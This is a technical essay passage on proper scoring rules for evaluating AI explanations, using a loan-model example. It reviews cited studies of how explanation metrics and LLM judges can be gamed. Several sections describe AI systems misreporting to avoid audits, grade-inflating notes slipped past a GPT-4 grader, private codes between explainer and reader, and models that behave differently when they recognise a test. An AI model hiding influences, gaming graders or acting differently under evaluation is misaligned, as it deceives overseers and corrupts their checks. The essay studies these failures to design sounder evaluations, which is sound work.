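1. The model answers an input *x* and explains the answer. The explanation, *e*, is now final.
2. The evaluator draws a changed input *x′* from ν, without looking at *e*.
3. The reader sees *x*, the answer, *e* and *x′*, and states a probability for each possible response to *x′*.
4. The model responds to *x′*, and the explanation earns the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to that response.

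The score is the average over many draws:

$$S(e)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x')}\big[\log r_e(y\mid x')\big]$$

Here *q*(*y* | *x′*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to *x′*, and *r*ₑ is the reader's forecast. For a deterministic model, *q* is always 0 or 1. In Shanklin and colleagues' scheme, ν supplies the comparisons, the log score is the assessment rule, and the mean is the aggregation rule.

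The proof takes two steps. For any one changed input, the expected log score equals minus the entropy of the model's response, minus the KL divergence from *q* to *r*ₑ. Averaging over ν gives

$$S(e)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[H(q(\cdot\mid x'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,r_e(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every explanation, because neither the model nor ν depends on *e*. The second averages divergences that are never negative, so it is zero exactly when the divergence is zero for almost every input that ν draws. The score therefore reaches its maximum if and only if the reader's forecasts match the model's behaviour on almost all tested inputs. (This assumes finitely many possible responses, which keeps the entropy finite.)

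The order of the steps matters. Suppose a model responds predictably to income but randomly to a change of employer. If the questions were chosen to match the explanation's topics, an explanation that never mentioned employers would score higher because it would not be tested on the random responses.

The proof is about the reader's forecasts, so two differently worded explanations get the same score if they lead to the same forecasts. If no explanation can lead the reader to the right forecasts, none can get the maximum score. Several of the limits below come from this dependence on the reader.

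### A loan model

This example uses a loan model with a simpler rule than the earlier one. It approves 95% of applicants with comfortable incomes, refuses 95% of those with low incomes, and ignores the postcode. It has approved someone with a comfortable income. Half of the tests lower the income and half change the postcode.

| Reader | Forecast of approval, lowered income | Forecast of approval, changed postcode | Score |
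|---|---|---|---|
| Told the true rule | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| At 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Uninformed, expects the approval to stand | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.78 |
| Told "your postcode decides" | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.85 |

With the true rule, the reader gives the actual response a probability of 0.95 in 95% of the tests and 0.05 in the rest, so the score is 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.20. No explanation can score higher, because the remaining loss comes from the model's own randomness.

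Exaggeration lowers the score. If "income almost always decides" leads the reader to forecast 0.01 and 0.99, the score is −0.24. A reader who forecast 0 and 1 would score minus infinity at the first exception, so an evaluator would have to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1 or use squared error. The same proof works for squared error, with a squared distance in place of the divergence.

### Choosing the baseline

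To find out whether an explanation is better than none, an evaluator has to subtract a baseline. If the baseline is the same reader without an explanation, who scores −0.78, an explanation can gain points without containing anything specific about the model. For example, a letter that reads "many things affect our decisions, and they are hard to predict" gains 0.09 if it corrects the reader's overconfidence by moving their probability from 0.7 to 0.5.

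The baseline should instead be the best forecast available without an explanation. Half of the tests end in approval, so the best forecast for someone who does not know which changes matter is 0.5. Against that baseline, the vague letter scores 0, the true rule scores 0.49 and the false claim scores −2.16.

Wu and Hartline (2024) prove a similar guarantee in *ElicitationGPT* for a system that scores students' reviews of each other's homework. On average, a student who has not read the homework cannot beat the score for answering "I don't know", whatever they write and even if the language model misreads it. The system still turns their text into a fixed forecast, and no fixed forecast scores better on average than forecasting the true frequencies. For the same reason, an explanation that contains no information about the model cannot beat the best baseline on average.

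"Best" needs a limit, because someone who could query the model on the changed inputs would need no explanation. It is reasonable to fit the baseline on separate cases, using only what the reader sees apart from the explanation. A better-informed baseline leaves less for the explanation to add. Someone who knows that banks care about income might forecast 0.2 after a lowered income and 0.9 after a changed postcode. Those forecasts score −0.25, so the true rule can add only 0.06.

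Subtracting the baseline does not change how explanations of one model rank, because it lowers every explanation's score by the same amount. *Tell Me Why* (2025) describes market scoring rules, which similarly pay each forecaster for the improvement over the previous forecast. Like Normalized Simulatability Gain, the score is still unsuitable for comparing different models.

### What degenerate explanations earn

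The forecasts in the next table are assumptions about a sensible reader who starts at 0.5 and already knows that the model approved the application.

| Explanation of the approval | Lowered income | Changed postcode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the application | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A comma that stands for "approved" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "You met our criteria" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Everything on your form mattered" | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
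| "Your employment record was in order" | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The first three give the reader no new information. The list of every factor leads the reader to expect that any change would endanger the approval, but changing the postcode would not. The last explanation may be true in saying that the employment record was in order, but it omits the deciding factor, so the reader expects approval even with a low income.

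A constant explanation's score depends on its content, so the bank could send "income decides, about 95% of the time" to every applicant and get full marks each time.

### When the report decides what gets checked

Zhang, Wang and colleagues have published a close relative of this score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, ask a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in a question influenced its answer. They replace one factor at a time, usually three times each, and record how often the answer changes. Their Counterfactual Brier Score is the squared difference between the ratings and these frequencies, with a minus sign. If the true frequency is Δ and the evaluator makes *n* replacements, a rating of *p* has an expected penalty of

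$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The second part is sampling noise, which the rating cannot affect. Therefore, only truthful ratings are optimal, provided that the ratings do not influence which factors the evaluator checks.

Checks cost money, so an evaluator might check mainly the factors the model rates as important. Suppose there are two factors, each of which changes the answer half the time, and the budget covers checking one. Truthful ratings have an expected penalty of 0.083, all of it from noise. If the model rates both factors at 0, the evaluator checks neither and the penalty is zero. In a simulation, an agent that maximised its expected score hid 36.9% of factors this way.

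Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for checks that do not depend on the ratings. In their simulation, a 10% reserve restored truthful reporting for about 98% of factors. But in the two-factor example, truthful reporting scores higher than staying silent only if the reserve exceeds 25%. If each factor changed the answer 10% of the time, the reserve would have to exceed 75%. The simulation calculated each factor's influence from three replacements, so no influence fell between 0 and one third. Hiding weak influences is probably harder to prevent than their simulation suggests.

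Real language models chose to hide factors when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each option. They hid factors much less consistently when they had to work out the incentive themselves, so the problem may grow as models get better at working out incentives.

Drawing every test independently of the explanation avoids the problem completely, but it uses many queries on factors that turn out not to matter. The Counterfactual Brier Score needs no reader, but it tests only one factor at a time. For the earlier applicant with both high debt and a short credit history, correcting either one alone did not change the refusal, so the right rating for each would be 0.

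### Turning prose into forecasts

A score for prose also depends on how the reader turns words into probabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the related point that scoring rules take a full set of probabilities, whereas language models output factual claims in ordinary language.

Wu and Hartline divide the translation into small steps. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment as a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then marks each student's review as agreeing with each point, disagreeing with it or not mentioning it. A review that doesn't mention a point counts as forecasting the point's usual frequency. Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is optimal if the language model interprets the reviews without error and each student either knows a point for certain or knows nothing about it.

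An evaluator could treat explanations similarly, by marking whether the text implies approval, refusal or neither for each changed input. An explanation would earn no points where it implies neither. But this method ignores degrees of belief, so "income decides 60% of the time" and "income decides 95% of the time" would get the same mark.

Asking a language model to grade the text directly is simpler but easy to game. Wu and Hartline added a note asking for a slightly higher grade to students' reviews. The note raised GPT-4's grades by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning about such tricks.

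Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They call a metric statistically aligned if it agrees with human ratings, and strategically aligned if nobody can raise the score without adding information. Language-model judges generally agreed best with human ratings, but manipulations such as rephrasing a text or overstating its claims raised the scores they gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge.

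Their best alternative splits a reference text into statements and asks a language model whether the candidate text supports each one. It then subtracts the candidate's support for statements from an unrelated reference, so generic wording adds little to the score. None of the 30 manipulations raised this score significantly.

A metric that gave every text the same score would also pass all 30 manipulation tests, so Xu and colleagues checked that scores fell when they removed or corrupted information. Their new metric missed 3 of 37 such changes. An older metric that compares whole texts also resisted every manipulation, but it missed 15 of the changes. The new metric's scores correlated only modestly with human ratings (0.20 to 0.47). *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) addresses this by searching among proper scores for those that best fit human preferences.

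These methods need a reference text, but nobody can write a reference explanation of a model's true reasons. The score built here instead uses the model's responses to changed inputs as the reference.

Xu and colleagues also give a bound that applies here. If a measured score is always within ε of the quantity it estimates, manipulation can raise the average measured score by at most 2ε. They warn that the error may be large for manipulated texts, because these differ from the texts the language model handles well. An explainer that searches thousands of wordings for the best score will tend to find ones whose scores are inflated by error.

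### Private codes and weak readers

Suppose a bank trains its explainer and its reader together, and the two come to use "your handwriting was neat" to mean "income decides". The reader's forecasts are perfect and the score is −0.20, but the applicant learns nothing true from the explanation.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in natural-language autoencoders, in which one network describes a language model's internal activation in words and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. As *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains, training favours a description if the second network can use it to reduce the error, whether or not the description is true.

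Dingeto trained small versions on artificial texts with known content. All five standard runs developed codes, meaning that the rebuilt activation depended on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a network that had never seen the first network's descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the substitute was not just worse at using descriptions.

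The remedy is to repeat the evaluation with several readers that never trained with the explainer. This requires more forecasts, and developers must keep some readers out of training altogether. It would not catch a misreading that all the readers share, so people should check a sample.

However, an independent reader may be too weak to use a good explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers after studying explanations of other outputs. On several datasets, these readers scored above 0.7 knowing only the class names. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. The readers apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without having learned anything about it.

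Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one comparison, one method associated dentists with "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave academic terms such as "professor" as evidence against the class, but both scored 0.712. When the researchers hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", the best explanations just revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several readers and testing more of the classifier's errors.

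Training the reader would help it use the explanations, but would also teach it any private code they contain. I would therefore report one score from a trained reader, to estimate how much information the text contains, and another from an independent reader, which would be closer to what an applicant learns from it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the best performance anyone could achieve with an explanation and its effect on real people's decisions. A large difference between the two scores could mean that the text contains a code or is merely difficult, and someone would have to read the explanations to find out which.

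### False claims that change no forecast

The bank could tell the applicant that income decides the outcome about 95% of the time and that the manager admired the applicant's handwriting. If no test changes the handwriting, the second claim does not worsen the score.

Dingeto measured how common such claims are in a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model. The autoencoder's descriptions allowed good reconstructions. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected only 28% of topics known to be present in the activation. Still, the score mostly reflected the general subject of the text, so a high score was not enough reason to trust the details.

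The same check would work for the constructed score. The evaluator alters each claim in turn and deletes it if the reader's forecasts stay the same. With ten claims and 100 changed inputs, this takes 1,000 extra forecasts but no further queries to the model. The check also deletes some true claims, such as harmless background, so a deletion does not show that a claim was false.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model so that a simple probe can read certain facts from its activations, and then compare the claims with the probe's output. In a small pretrained model, a probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The training barely affected the model's ability to predict text. But it covers only facts the developer chose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training.

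### Length limits

When explanations have a length limit, the best one depends on the scoring rule and on ν, as it did for the one-fact letters. The evaluator should therefore announce the limit, the rule and ν in advance.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for each word. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, an eight-word statement of the true rule would lose 0.08 and keep most of its gain of 0.49. But suppose the model reverses its usual behaviour on 1% of the tested inputs. Disclosing that exception would add 0.01 × (2.85 − 0.20), or about 0.026, to the score, which is less than the penalty for three words. A truthful explainer would leave it out, even if the exception concerned race.

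The tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that a good score can control padding without a length penalty. Adding empty sentences did not raise their new metric, while cutting texts to about a tenth of their length lowered it. An explanation padded with harmless true sentences would probably keep its score too, so applicants still need a limit on length.

### Inputs that the test never draws

If ν never changes the applicant's race, describing race as irrelevant doesn't lower an explanation's score. Zhang and colleagues' proof also requires every factor to be checked, since an unchecked factor can have any rating.

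The remedy is to give every factor some chance of being tested, but rare tests have little weight. If 1% of the tests change race and the model then usually reverses its decision, a false denial loses only the 0.026 calculated above. Because responses vary randomly, an evaluator would need about 500 tests to distinguish this loss from chance. Scoring the race tests separately takes far fewer tests, because the average loss on them is 2.65 and a handful would usually be enough. However, the evaluator has to know in advance which factors to score separately. Combinations are harder still, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

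Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate the search for prompt changes that affect a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

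Each investigation costs roughly $1–2 with an expensive investigator, and cheaper ones can cut that by more than 90%. An evaluator could add the edits to ν as long as the investigator never sees the explanation under test. A worst-case search that uses the explanation can also find serious failures, but its results should be left out of the average because the proof does not cover them.

### Models that recognise the test

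A wrapped model could ignore race whenever an application looks artificial and use it otherwise. The explanation "Race plays no part" would then get a perfect score, even though it would be false for every real applicant.

Evaluators can make this harder by testing with real records, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, and mixing the tests with ordinary applications. But real records that differ in only one or two features can be scarce, especially for unusual applicants, and a bank may not be allowed to share them. Public datasets are easier to get, but they were probably in the language model's training data, and the model might recognise them.

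### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

If two figures always change together in the tests, as in the earlier example of a debt recorded in both dollars and euros, the score cannot show which one a model uses. An evaluator can find out by changing only one figure, although this produces applications that no real person would submit.

If two models respond identically to every possible input, no score based on behaviour can distinguish them. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. To test claims about the computation, an evaluator could ask the reader to forecast what happens when the model's internal activations are changed. The same proof would apply, with changes to activations in place of changed inputs. This test requires access to the model's internals and risks putting the model in states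 that it never reaches by itself. A model may also store information that has no effect on what it does. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

In CHIVE's tests, Karvonen and colleagues gave a reader three kinds of tool that describe a model's activations, and none improved the reader's predictions of how prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour. But in cases where the edit changed the behaviour, one was described as causing the other only 0.6% of the time by one of the tools, a natural-language autoencoder.
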